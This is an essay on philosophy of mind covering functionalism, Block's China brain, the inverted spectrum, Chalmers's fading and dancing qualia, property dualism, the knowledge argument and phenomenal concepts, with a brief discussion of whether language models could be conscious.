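Some objections are practical. One is that the system would be extremely slow, but Block replied that we can imagine meeting intelligent creatures so slow that we could follow their conversations only with time-lapse photography. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to its size. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they argued that a system as complex as a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about such a crowd. The number is so large because Block gave each person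 one entry in the table, and even a hundred million cells, each either on or off, have about 10^30,000,000 possible combinations.

If each person played the part of one neuron, the system would need far fewer people, but still about 86 billion, which is more than there are. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* concedes that China's population is too small and that the citizens would get bored. The story still makes sense, though, and if such a system would have no mental states like ours, almost every kind of functionalism is false.

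Putnam's hypothesis already included a clause to exclude cases of this sort: nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that each have the organisation needed for pain. He wanted to rule out a swarm of bees as a single subject of pain. Block replied with a story in which tiny people in a distant part of the universe build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them to imitate ordinary matter. You move there, eat food made of these ships, and after a few years consist mostly of them. Your neurons would work as they always had, so it is hard to believe that you would stop feeling pain, even though your parts would now contain creatures that can feel pain themselves.

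Other functionalists think the intuition about the nation is a prejudice against minds that are slow or widely spread out. After all, a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem a likely place for experience either. Block answered that we know brains can have experiences because we have brains ourselves. We have no such knowledge of the nation, and the best explanation of its winces is that its designers wanted it to imitate a person. This is a good reason not to treat the winces as evidence of pain, but not a reason to think the nation feels no pain.

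Sydney Shoemaker argued that a functional duplicate of a person could not lack experience. The duplicate would believe it was in pain, and would have formed this belief in the same way as the person. If it could be wrong, he thought, none of us could know that our own experiences are real. Block and others rejected this argument. One possible reply is that people know their pains by feeling them, which a duplicate without experience would not do.

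The nation example is therefore a reason to doubt functionalism, but only as strong as the intuition behind it. Even some dualists do not share that intuition. David Chalmers, for example, thinks that a system with the right organisation would be conscious. He bases this on a thought experiment in which silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons.

### The inverted spectrum

In another of Block's examples, a doctor fits one of two identical twins at birth with lenses that swap red and green. Both twins learn to call grass "green" and fire engines "red", and by the age of 21 they are functionally equivalent. Yet grass may look to one twin the way fire engines look to the other. If so, their experiences differ even though they play the same roles, and functionalism has left something out.

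Block offered the lenses as only some evidence that the twin's colour experiences are inverted. An adult who put them in would say that red things now looked the way green things used to, but the twin has no earlier experiences to compare with. His brain might have developed so that grass looks the same to him as it does to his brother.

Functionalists also reply that colours are not symmetrical. People can distinguish more shades in some parts of the range than in others, and colours differ in their links to emotion. Swapping colour experiences would therefore change people's judgements about which colours are alike, and a careful enough test could detect this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there could be creatures whose colour experiences were perfectly symmetrical. Swapping their colour experiences would make no functional difference, so the reply defends functionalism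 about human colour vision better than functionalism in general.

Block reports that people who have had a lobotomy often say that their pains feel the same as before but no longer bother them. If being bothered is part of what pain is, these patients are contradicting themselves, yet they seem to make sense. A functionalist could answer that enough of pain's role remains, since the patients still notice their pains and report them.

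None of these cases refutes physicalism. If the twins have different colour experiences when they look at grass, an identity theorist can say their brains are in different states. Block suggested that the felt character of an experience might be a physical and chemical state, distinct from the experience's functional role.

### Systems without neurons

If functionalism is true, anything with a state in the right role can feel pain, whether or not it has neurons. It doesn't follow that a computer could feel pain just by running the right program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) distinguishes functionalism from computational functionalism, which adds that the relevant roles consist in processing information. A titanium pump can do the work of a heart, but a program that models a heart doesn't move blood. Similarly, if the role of pain includes changing hormone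 levels and keeping a body alive, a program that only represented those effects would not fill it.

Chandaria and colleagues arrange theories of consciousness by the level of description critical to each. The levels, starting with the coarsest, are behaviour, the computations a system performs, the physical causal structure that performs them, the workings of a whole organism, and the organism together with its surroundings. Two computers running the same program on very different hardware could match at the level of computation but differ in physical causal structure.

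They then use probability theory to combine a person's confidence in each level with the evidence about a particular system. For current language models, the result ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which levels the person favours and how generously they read the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures show how much the assumptions matter and don't estimate the real probability.

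Researchers developed most of the theories to explain human consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) notes that it is unclear how strictly to apply the theories' requirements to other systems, and that a very simple system can satisfy most of them if they are read loosely. Language models also raise Block's worry about imitation. Their developers train them to write as people do, so a model's report of pain is much weaker evidence than a person's.

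The framework works whether or not consciousness is physical. A property dualist can agree that experience always accompanies a certain organisation, but hold that a law of nature links the two. So even a perfect test for which systems are conscious would not show that consciousness consists in their organisation.

### Does consciousness need a living body?

Some philosophers and scientists, including John Searle and Anil Seth, think consciousness depends on biology. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend a strong version of this view. They think only a system that continually produces its own parts and its own boundary can be conscious, as a living cell does when it rebuilds its membrane. They don't require the system to contain carbon, but they know of no artificial system that qualifies.

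Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that a conscious subject must be separate from the rest of the world, and that only living things set their own boundaries. With a computer, we decide whether the boundary includes the power supply. But an organism's boundary is not obviously the boundary of an experience, since much of what happens inside the body is not felt. Bekkers and Ciaunica connect the two boundaries by assuming a form of idealism in which each subject is a self-maintaining part of a field that is itself experiential.

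They also repeat Searle's point that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. This is true, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the argument assumes an answer to whether consciousness is more like a storm or a calculation. A functionalist could even agree that consciousness requires life, if staying alive is part of the role that conscious states play.

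### Must physicalists be functionalists?

Bekkers and Ciaunica also argue against physicalism as a whole. They accept Kim's view that mental states must be identical with physical states to affect behaviour. They claim that physicalists can understand this identity only as functional reduction, which means that pain is whatever physical state plays the causal role of pain. But no causal role captures how red looks or how pain feels, as the inverted spectrum seems to show. They conclude that physicalists must either deny that experiences have a felt character or admit that this character has no effects.

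The claim about functional reduction is false, because an identity theorist need not define pain by its role. As Papineau argues, pain's causes and effects can be evidence of which state it is without being what makes it pain. If pain is a neural state that affects behaviour, then pain affects behaviour. Bekkers and Ciaunica themselves call the identity theory coherent in an appendix, where they cite Place and Smart.

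They also say that functional reduction commits physicalists to the view that silicon with the right organisation would have the same mental states as a brain. The identity theory does not imply this. If pain is a type of neural state, a silicon system that lacks that state is not in pain, however well it imitates someone who is. Even realiser functionalists need not say that the silicon system and the person are in the same state, since a different state fills the role in each.

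Bekkers and Ciaunica's remaining objection to the identity theory is that it makes the felt character of experience nothing more than brain activity. Identity theorists accept this, so Bekkers and Ciaunica need a separate argument that felt character could not be brain activity.

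## What does property dualism claim?

Property dualists agree with Bekkers and Ciaunica that the felt character of an experience is distinct from brain activity, but they need not conclude that matter is mental. They can hold that some ordinary matter, including at least living brains, also has felt qualities, and that basic laws of nature determine which felt qualities go with which physical states.

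Let P be the complete physical state of the world while a woman has a toothache, and let F be how the toothache feels. A property dualist holds that F is not identical with any physical property and that P could have existed without F. On this view, P never occurs without F in our world because a law of nature ties F to P, but that law could have been different. Non-reductive physicalists also deny that F is identical with a physical property, but they think P could not exist without F, whatever the laws of nature.

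Substance dualists and property dualists disagree about what kind of thing has experiences such as toothache. Substance dualists think that every person has a soul, or is one, and that the soul is in some way responsible for the person's mental life, according to Zimmerman's *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2005). Property dualists, as Vintiadis describes them in *Property Dualism*, recognise only one basic kind of thing, material substance, which has both physical and mental properties. David Chalmers's broader definition of property dualism allows for souls but doesn't require them. Property dualism also doesn't imply that consciousness survives death or is received from elsewhere, since the laws of nature may tie experience to working brains.

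### Chalmers's psychophysical laws

Chalmers defended the best-known version of property dualism in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He argued that a physical duplicate of a person could lack experience, and concluded that the physical facts and the laws of physics do not determine who is conscious. In a 1997 exchange with John Searle in *The New York Review of Books*, he argued that someone who knew where every particle was could in principle work out where the pigs were. To work out which creatures were conscious, they would also need "bridging" laws that connect physical processes to experience.

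He proposed that scientists accept some of these psychophysical laws as basic, much as physicists accepted new laws for electromagnetism. The psychophysical laws would add to physics without correcting it, since every human action would still have a physical explanation.

Searle objected that a world without consciousness would have different laws of nature, so it would not be a true duplicate of ours. Chalmers replied that only the bridging laws would differ, and that anyone who must count laws about consciousness as basic has accepted property dualism. This is a good reply to Searle, who granted that such a world involves no contradiction. It wouldn't persuade an identity theorist, who denies that a world with all the same neural firing could lack pain.

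In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) separates the question of how strong the link between brains and experience is from the question of which physical properties matter to it. Physicalists and property dualists disagree about the strength of the link, but they can agree about which properties matter. Chalmers's answer to the second question is the system's organisation.

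### The principle of organisational invariance

Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by the number of parts it has, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's state depends on inputs and on the earlier states of all the parts. The definition also includes the rules that determine the system's outputs. The parts of a brain could be its neurons, but it doesn't matter what the parts are made of.

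According to his principle of organisational invariance, two systems with the same organisation have exactly the same kind of experience if they are in corresponding states. Without this condition, the principle might imply that a man has the same experiences as his sleeping twin. The description of a system's organisation must also be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

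Matching behaviour does not guarantee matching consciousness. Searle offered patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, as a counterexample. They may be fully conscious yet behave like people who are unconscious. Chalmers replied that far more happens in their heads than in an unconscious person's, so their organisation is different.

### Replacing the neurons

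Chalmers's first argument for the principle starts by supposing that it is false, and that a silicon copy of you, with your exact organisation, feels nothing. Surgeons could then turn you into such a copy gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every incoming signal just as the neuron did, then do the same with a neighbouring neuron, and so on until no neurons remain. Your organisation never changes, so you go on talking and acting as you would have anyway. But the finished copy feels nothing, so your experience must have disappeared along the way.

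Your whole visual experience might vanish all at once when the surgeons replace a particular neuron with a chip. They could then switch the experience on and off by swapping the two. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because in every known basic law of physics, one quantity varies continuously with another.

The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines a man called Joe who is halfway through the operation and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only faint pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only the mildest twinge. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired. Joe's reasoning is intact, so he would be conscious and rational yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds it more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which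 case the silicon copy is conscious too.

Searle describes a different outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. The reply is convincing unless a person's thoughts can change while everything in his brain works as before.

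The fading argument doesn't show that the silicon copy would have the same experiences as you. It might see blue where you see red, and the halfway cases might see something in between, without anyone being badly wrong. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility, which he considers stronger. Suppose the surgeons replace a tenth of the brain at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so replacing at least one of the tenths must change the colour noticeably. The surgeons then put two versions of that tenth in one head, one made of neurons and one of chips, with a switch between them.

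When someone flips the switch, the colour you experience as you stare at the apple changes from red to blue, and it changes back when they flip the switch again. You notice nothing, because your organisation is the same in both positions and you have no tendency to say or do anything different. Chalmers calls these "dancing qualia". He thinks a rational person who was paying attention would notice so large a change, and concludes that the colour would not change.

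Chalmers admits that the argument doesn't rule out a swap between two shades too similar for anyone to tell apart, or a swap at the edge of vision where nobody is paying attention. He also admits that it doesn't apply directly to a copy that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because the two circuits would not work together. These gaps matter little, since it would be strange if experience depended on organisation in every case except these.

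The same reasoning applies to Ned Block's nation-sized brain, if its citizens reproduce the organisation of a brain's neurons. Tiny people with radios could replace your neurons one at a time, and Chalmers accepts that the crowd as a whole would then have your experiences, although no individual member would.

### A dualist who accepts silicon minds

Chalmers is a dualist who calls his view "nonreductive functionalism", a combination Searle found odd. Chalmers holds that a law of nature guarantees pain whenever a certain functional state occurs, but he does not identify the pain with that state. Because the law concerns organisation, it applies equally to neurons, silicon or anything else organised in the right way.

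Other property dualists could say that the laws concern the chemistry of living cells, and that silicon copies feel nothing. Accepting property dualism therefore doesn't settle which systems are conscious. Even Chalmers's principle covers only systems that share our organisation in detail, so it gives no reason to think a program is conscious just because it talks like a person. Perhaps only cells can have that organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with laws of nature that prevent any other material from having it.

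The replacement argument is weak where it relies on people's reports of their experience. Chalmers suggests that someone could in principle undergo the switching experiment and report that the apple stayed red, and that this evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute". But the chips preserve everything that leads to speech, so the person would give this report whether or not their experience of the colour changed, and the report therefore supports neither theory.

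The argument depends instead on the premise that rational, conscious beings are roughly right about their own experiences, but all our evidence for this comes from creatures with neurons. An identity theorist who thinks that pain is a type of neural activity should expect the chips to stop the pain but not the complaints about it, and can add that we have never met anyone like Joe because nobody has had the operation. Joe's case is still awkward for identity theorists because they have to accept that a thoughtful man could be so wrong about his own headache.

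The premise is awkward for Chalmers too, because he thinks a physical duplicate of a person could exist in another possible world and insist that it was in pain while feeling nothing. He can therefore say only that the laws of our world keep judgements and experiences matched, which amounts to expecting those laws to be orderly. This expectation is reasonable, and Chalmers argues that his conclusion is plausible, not that it is proven. But someone who does not share the expectation has little reason to accept the conclusion.

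### Jackson, Kim and the emergentists

Frank Jackson defended property dualism in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), fourteen years before Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*. He argued that someone could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what it is like to see red. He also held that felt qualities have no physical effects. Chalmers agrees that we can explain behaviour without mentioning felt qualities, but he leaves open whether they cause anything.

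Jaegwon Kim conceded much less to dualism in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). He argued that we can reduce a belief or a desire to whatever physical state plays its causal role, and that we can do the same for the ability to tell red from green and for the similarities and differences between experiences. But he held that we cannot reduce how each experience feels in itself, because no causal role seems to distinguish people whose colour experiences are inverted. Kim thought this small remainder left physicalism nearly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless counts the book, with Jackson's paper and Chalmers's book, among the classic defences of property dualism.

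Emergentists hold that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. In one sense, nobody disputes this. A glass of water is liquid although no single molecule is, and the way the molecules move past one another is enough to make it liquid. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad made the stronger claim that some properties of a whole do not follow from even complete knowledge of its parts, so that scientists can discover the laws connecting the two only by observation.

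An emergentist of Broad's kind who says this about felt qualities is a property dualist. Many emergentists add that the new properties have effects of their own, though Jackson denied in 1982 that felt qualities do. Broad suspected that even chemistry needed laws of this sort, and biologists of his time argued about whether life did. Physicists and biologists later explained chemical bonds and living processes without such laws. This history is a reason to be cautious about claiming that experience needs them, though Chalmers would reply that chemists and biologists only had to explain structure and behaviour.

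### Laws that dangle from physics

Smart's complaint about "nomological danglers" applies directly to psychophysical laws, because physicists could remove one of these laws without changing any prediction about how matter moves.

Chalmers can reply that a theory has to account for experience as well as movement, and that explanation in every science ends with basic laws that have no explanation themselves. Smart himself accepted that simplicity is a decisive reason to accept physicalism only if the arguments against physicalism fail.

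Smart's other point, that basic laws usually concern simple things, is harder to answer. Organisational invariance concerns the arrangement of a whole brain. Chalmers accepts that it is not a basic law and hopes that a deeper theory will explain it. He also accepts that it doesn't specify which organisation produces which experience. In *The Conscious Mind* he explored the idea that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. If this were true of all information, even a thermostat might have some very simple experience. If it were true only of some, the theory would need a further rule to identify which. Chalmers remained neutral between these options and wrote that the idea was more likely wrong than right. Property dualists have therefore described the kind of law they need but have not found a convincing example.

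### Searle's denial that anything is added

Searle accepts much of what property dualists say but rejects their conclusion. In *Why I am not a property dualist* (2008), he says that neurons cause conscious states and that these states are higher-level features of the brain, much as solidity is a higher-level feature of a collection of molecules. He calls this view "biological naturalism".

Searle holds that consciousness is causally reducible, because everything it does is done by neurons. He also holds that it is irreducible in another sense, because it exists only when someone experiences it, so no objective description of the brain describes how it feels. Property dualists infer that consciousness is something over and above the brain's physical features. Searle rejects this inference by comparing consciousness to the solidity of a piston, which has no powers beyond those of the piston's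 molecules. Nobody thinks that solidity is an added ingredient, or that it does nothing, since a piston made of butter wouldn't work.

He blames the mistake on the habit of dividing the world into the mental and the physical. He points out that election results in Florida don't fit comfortably into either category.

Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, replies that Searle confuses causing something with constituting it. The molecules in a piston constitute its solidity. Once they hold together in the right way, the piston is solid, and no further law is needed to make it so. But if neurons cause a conscious state that we cannot reduce to them, the state is distinct from its cause, as property dualists believe. On Sepetyi's reading, Searle's view differs from property dualism only in wording.

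The dispute becomes clearer if we drop the words "mental" and "physical" and ask whether the same neurons could fire in the same way without any experience. If Searle thinks they could, he is a property dualist by the definition used here. If he thinks they couldn't, even under different laws, the comparison with the piston holds and he is a non-reductive physicalist. He admits that the idea involves no contradiction, which suggests the first answer but doesn't commit him to it. A description can be free of contradiction and still describe something impossible, such as water that is not H2O.

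### Does property dualism lead to substance dualism?

Many philosophers regard property dualism as respectable and substance dualism as hopeless. Lycan (2012) argues that substance dualism is no less plausible than property dualism and has two advantages over it. Other philosophers argue that property dualists are already committed to substance dualism.

Schneider (2009), in *Why Property Dualists Must Reject Physicalism About Substance*, addresses the view that some properties are non-physical but all substances are physical. On one theory of substance, an object is a bundle of its properties. A mind's bundle would include felt qualities, so it would not be wholly physical. On another theory, an object has an underlying bearer that supports its properties. The bearer has no character by itself, so only the properties could make the object physical, and some of those are non-physical.

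This is a problem for anyone who thinks a person is purely physical, but a property dualist can agree that people are partly non-physical. Descartes thought the mind could exist without a body, but Schneider's argument doesn't show that any part of a person could.

Zimmerman's 2010 argument starts from the fact that brains have no exact edges. Countless lumps of matter in your head overlap almost completely, differing by a few atoms, and each is about as good a candidate for being your brain as the others. A basic law should attach your pain to one definite thing, but no lump is a clearly better candidate than the rest. The problem would not arise if the pain belonged to a soul, or to an exactly bounded physical thing somewhere in the brain, though it is hard to say what that thing could be. A property dualist might also deny that the bearer of a pain needs exact boundaries, but this reply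 is less convincing if the laws about pain are as basic as those of physics.

Ralph Weir argues that a mind could exist by itself. Property dualists often reason that we can conceive of a body without experience, so such a body is possible. But we also seem able to conceive of experience without a body, as Descartes did when he imagined that the physical world was an illusion. If conceiving is a good guide to what is possible in the first case, it should be in the second, so something non-physical could exist alone.

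The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that a property dualist could accept the case of a body without a mind but find a mind without a body inconceivable. For example, they might think that a mind remains the same mind over time only because of its relation to a body. But they would then have to explain why our imagination is reliable about bodies without minds and misleads us about minds without bodies.

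Jackson and Chalmers have both moved away from the positions that made them famous. Jackson had given up property dualism for physicalism by 2003. According to Sepetyi, Chalmers said in 2013 that his sympathies were divided between substance dualism and Russellian monism, the view that experience depends on the inner nature of matter. In 2016, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said he preferred substance dualism to property dualism. He is attracted to a naturalistic kind of substance dualism, which Sepetyi distinguishes from Descartes's. On this view, the self that has experiences is non-physical, but the laws of nature allow it to exist only with a working brain or something relevantly similar.

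## Do the physical facts leave out what experience is like?

Most arguments for property dualism begin with a limit on knowledge. It seems someone could learn everything science can teach about toothache and still not know what a toothache feels like. Philosophers disagree about whether this means the feeling is a further, non-physical fact, or only that people can know the same physical fact in two ways.

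### Nagel's bat

Most bats find their way by sonar. They make rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, movement and texture of the things around them. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, assumed that bats have experiences, since they are mammals, and pointed out that sonar is unlike any of our senses. He wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. If you imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in your mouth at dusk, you are imagining only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does.

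Nagel argued that we can understand facts about experience only from a particular kind of point of view, whereas we can understand physical facts from many. A Martian scientist with no sense of sight, for example, could still learn what lightning is. He wasn't saying that experiences are private, since people often know what others feel because they are similar enough to take up each other's point of view.

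This is a problem for J. J. C. Smart's comparison between pain and lightning. When physicists identified lightning with an electrical discharge, they could ignore how the flash looks to people, and ignoring it brought them closer to what lightning really is. But how an experience seems to the person having it is what we want to explain, so we can't leave it out.

Nagel thought that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, but he also wrote, "It would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false." He compared us to an ancient Greek philosopher who is told that matter is energy. The philosopher knows what "is" means but has no theory that would make sense of the claim.

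Nagel added that we can have evidence for something we don't understand. Suppose someone who knows nothing about insects locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. She has good reason to think that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but she has no idea how it changed. Nagel thought that we similarly have some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes, without understanding how this could be true. He hoped that philosophers would develop new concepts for describing experiences to people who can't have them, so that, for example, we could explain something about seeing to a person blind from birth.

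### What Mary learns

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, argued for a stronger conclusion, that the physical facts leave out information about experience. He objected that physicalists make no special claims about how well people can imagine unfamiliar experiences, so our failure to imagine a bat's experience doesn't threaten their view.

His first example was a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everybody else. Fred says the two colours are as different to him as yellow and blue. Scientists might find out everything about his eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like. If surgeons could give other people eyes and brains like Fred's, those people would expect to find out.

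Jackson made the same point about ordinary colours by imagining Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She studies the world through a black-and-white television and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Nobody has lived Mary's life, but the vision scientist Knut Nordby studied colour although he was colour-blind. *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a book to which he contributed.

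In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Jackson set out the argument in roughly this form:

1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about other people, including every physical fact about their colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something about other people that she did not know before, namely what it is like for them to see red.
3. Therefore some facts about other people are not physical.

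"Physical" is meant broadly here. Mary knows all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and the causal role of every brain state, so if the argument works, it refutes functionalism as well as the identity theory. She also reasons perfectly, so any gap in her knowledge isn't due to a failure to work out what follows from the facts she knows.

It matters that Mary learns about other people when she first sees red. Physicalists can easily accept that there are new facts about her own experience, because her brain has changed. But other people were seeing red all along, and she thought she knew everything about them.

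### Levine's explanatory gap

Joseph Levine's argument in *Materialism and Qualia* is more cautious. Once we know that heat is the motion of molecules, we can understand why it makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, and nothing important about heat remains unexplained except how warmth feels. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, that would explain why an injured person pulls away, but not why the injury hurts the way it does. Similarly, nothing about the brain process that occurs when we look at a ripe apple seems to fit the look of red better than the look of green.

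A physicalist could answer that every explanation ends with some unexplained fact. Physicists, for example, do not derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic. Levine accepts this for basic physics but finds it odd that an unexplained fact should first appear in something as complicated as a brain. Smart made a similar complaint about the dualist's psychophysical laws. Levine's version is a problem for physicalists who say that pain just is a certain neural state and that nothing more can be said.

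Being unable to explain how experience could be physical doesn't show that it isn't. Suppose a caterpillar is locked in a safe, and a woman who knows nothing about insects later opens it and finds a butterfly. She can't explain how one became the other, but this doesn't mean that the safe contained two animals, because her ignorance is enough to account for her failure to explain the change. In 1983, Levine similarly thought that pain might be a physical state even if nobody could see why that state hurts.

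However, a biologist could tell the woman about metamorphosis, whereas Levine doubted that more facts about neurons would help in the case of pain. Physicalists therefore need to explain why the gap would remain even if physicalism were true. Levine became less confident that they could. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he wrote in 2019 that he was strongly inclined towards a form of property dualism in which basic psychophysical laws give rise to experience.

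### Does Mary learn a fact?

Daniel Dennett thought that Mary would learn nothing. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he imagined that her captors try to fool her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. Mary spots the trick at once, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect a nervous system and recognises the effect of blue on her own. Dennett thought we feel sure she would learn something only because we picture her knowing a great deal rather than everything.

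Dennett was right that nobody can imagine knowing all the physical facts. But Mary could spot the trick by working out from her own reactions that the banana is blue, and still learn at that moment how blue looks. For Dennett's objection to work, she must have known how blue looks before she left the room. In a later essay, *What RoboMary Knows* (2007), he tried to show how she could have known this, using the example of a robot that has never seen colours. The robot works out from its physical knowledge what state seeing a red tomato would put it in, and then puts itself into that state. Critics reply that the robot would learn what red is like by being in the state, not by deducing it from the physical facts.

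David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed that Mary gains something, but they thought it was a set of abilities. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight. Someone who has read everything about bicycles also gains something when they first ride one, but this doesn't show that the books left out a fact.

Jackson replied that Mary gains these abilities and also learns a fact. Suppose she once heard a lecture on whether we can know anything about other minds. After seeing a tomato, she concludes that she now knows what other people experience, but she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. She doubts whether other people's experiences are like hers, which is a question of fact, and doesn't doubt her abilities, which stay the same throughout.

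This is a good reply, though Jackson admitted it was not a proof. Michael Tye raised a different problem for the ability view. While you look at one of the hundreds of shades on a paint chart, you know what that exact shade is like. But a minute later you may be unable to imagine it or to pick it out from the shades next to it. So knowing what an experience is like can't just be a matter of having these abilities.

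Earl Conee suggested that Mary becomes acquainted with a property of experience that she already knew all about. Similarly, someone who knew every fact about Paris but had never been there would become acquainted with the city by visiting it, even if they learned no new facts.

Paul Churchland, who had earlier defended a similar view, argued that if the knowledge argument refuted physicalism, it would refute dualism too. He reasoned that Mary could listen to lectures about non-physical qualities on her black-and-white television and still learn something when she saw red. Jackson replied that such lectures could not tell her everything about those qualities, whereas lectures could plausibly teach her all of physics. This answers Churchland's objection, because dualists need not claim that lectures can convey the whole truth about experience.

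Conee's suggestion is more plausible than the ability view, because Mary clearly becomes acquainted with something. But she also comes to believe that other people's experiences of tomatoes have been like this. Unlike acquaintance with red, that belief can be true or false, and a physicalist still has to say what it is about.

### Phenomenal concepts

Brian Loar and David Papineau accept that Mary gains new knowledge but deny that she learns a new fact. On their view, seeing red gives her a new concept of that experience, and the concept gives her a new way of knowing a fact she already knew.

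But people who have two concepts of one thing usually identify it by two of its features, as with the morning star and the evening star. If Mary's new concept identified a brain state by a second feature, such as how the state feels, Max Black's objection would return, because a dualist could ask whether that feature is physical.

Loar's 1990 solution was that concepts of experience need no second feature. He started from the ability to recognise a kind of thing without any theory about it, as when you see a cactus and think "one of those again". You recognise the cactus by how it looks to you, which is a further fact about it. But Loar thought that you recognise a pain by the pain itself. Philosophers call a concept of this sort a phenomenal concept, and they call the use of such concepts to defend physicalism the phenomenal concept strategy.

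Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. To talk about the word "cat", I write the word itself inside quotation marks. Similarly, a thought about a present experience has the form "that state: ___", with the experience itself filling the blank.

*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog, 2012) holds a similar view. A thought can be about water whichever neurons make it up, as long as it has the right connections to water. But a thought about the pain I feel now is about pain partly because it contains that pain. My thoughts about past pains and other people's pains depend on thoughts of this kind.

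On this account, Mary could not think about red in the new way while she was in her room, because she had no experience to put in the blank. She can once she sees a tomato, but the experience she then thinks about is a brain state she had already read about in her textbooks.

The account also explains why Levine's gap would remain however much neuroscientists discovered. A phenomenal concept does not describe pain by its causes and effects, so we can never deduce a conclusion that uses the concept from a list of causes and effects. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2007), Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet argue that whatever physical information people have, they will always be able to think that it might all be true without "this" feeling being present.

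Nagel had anticipated part of this idea in a footnote. We imagine a brain state by imagining that we see it, but we imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state that resembles being in pain. We can imagine either without the other, so they will seem separable even if neither can exist without the other.

### "Now" and "here"

John Perry and others compare phenomenal concepts to the concepts expressed by "now" and "here". A lost hiker may have a perfect map that shows every path and stream, yet not know which point on it is here. Someone who wakes in a windowless room may have a calendar listing every event in history, yet not know which of them is happening now. When she finds out that it is noon on 3 May, she learns something useful, even though the calendar left out no event.

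The comparison shows that a description can cover everything in the world and still leave someone with something to learn. So Jackson can't assume that if Mary learns something, her books must have left out part of the world.

But Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that Mary's case is different. The hiker is ignorant only because of her own position, and a rescuer who has the same map and can see her knows exactly where she is. Another scientist raised in a black-and-white room, however, could know every physical fact about Mary and still not know what it is like for her to see a tomato.

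Second, anyone can think "I am in this state now", whatever state they are in, and they learn almost nothing from the thought. Mary learns what the state is like, which is much more informative. These are good reasons to think that a phenomenal concept is more than a word like "now" applied to a brain state. Loar and Papineau give more ambitious accounts, which need a separate reply.

### Chalmers's dilemma

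Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do what physicalists want. His argument uses zombies, physical duplicates of people that have no experiences. It requires only that zombies are conceivable, which most supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy accept, and not that they are possible. Let C be whatever feature of our concepts is supposed to explain our special knowledge of experience.

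1. Either we can conceive of zombies that lack C, or we can't.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not fully explain why we have C.
3. If we can't, then zombies have C but lack our knowledge of experience, so C does not explain that knowledge.
4. Therefore either the physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our knowledge.

The second premise applies the test that led to the original gap. If we can conceive of all the physical facts without pain, those facts don't make it clear why there is pain, and the same goes for C.

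Chalmers supports the third premise by imagining Mary's zombie twin leaving her room. The twin would gain the ability to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she could think "I am in this state now". But she would learn nothing about her experiences, because she has none.

Papineau's quotation marks illustrate the problem. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can insert one of its own internal states, N, into a representation of the form "that state: N". If the engineer replaced N with a different state, M, that had the same effects, we would not expect the system to detect the change. So this kind of quotation doesn't seem to give the system any knowledge of what N is like in itself. If we assume from the start that N is a felt experience, the system might know what N is like, but we would have assumed what we wanted to explain.

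Balog mentions a related objection from Levine, that the physical presence of a state in a thought doesn't explain how the thinker is aware of the state. All our thoughts involve sodium ions, for example, but thinking doesn't make us aware of sodium.

Some physicalists reply that Mary's zombie twin learns as much as Mary does, but about a different state that plays the same role in the twin's life as experience plays in ours. Chalmers answers that this is a different thought experiment, because a zombie is supposed to have no inner life, rather than an unfamiliar one.

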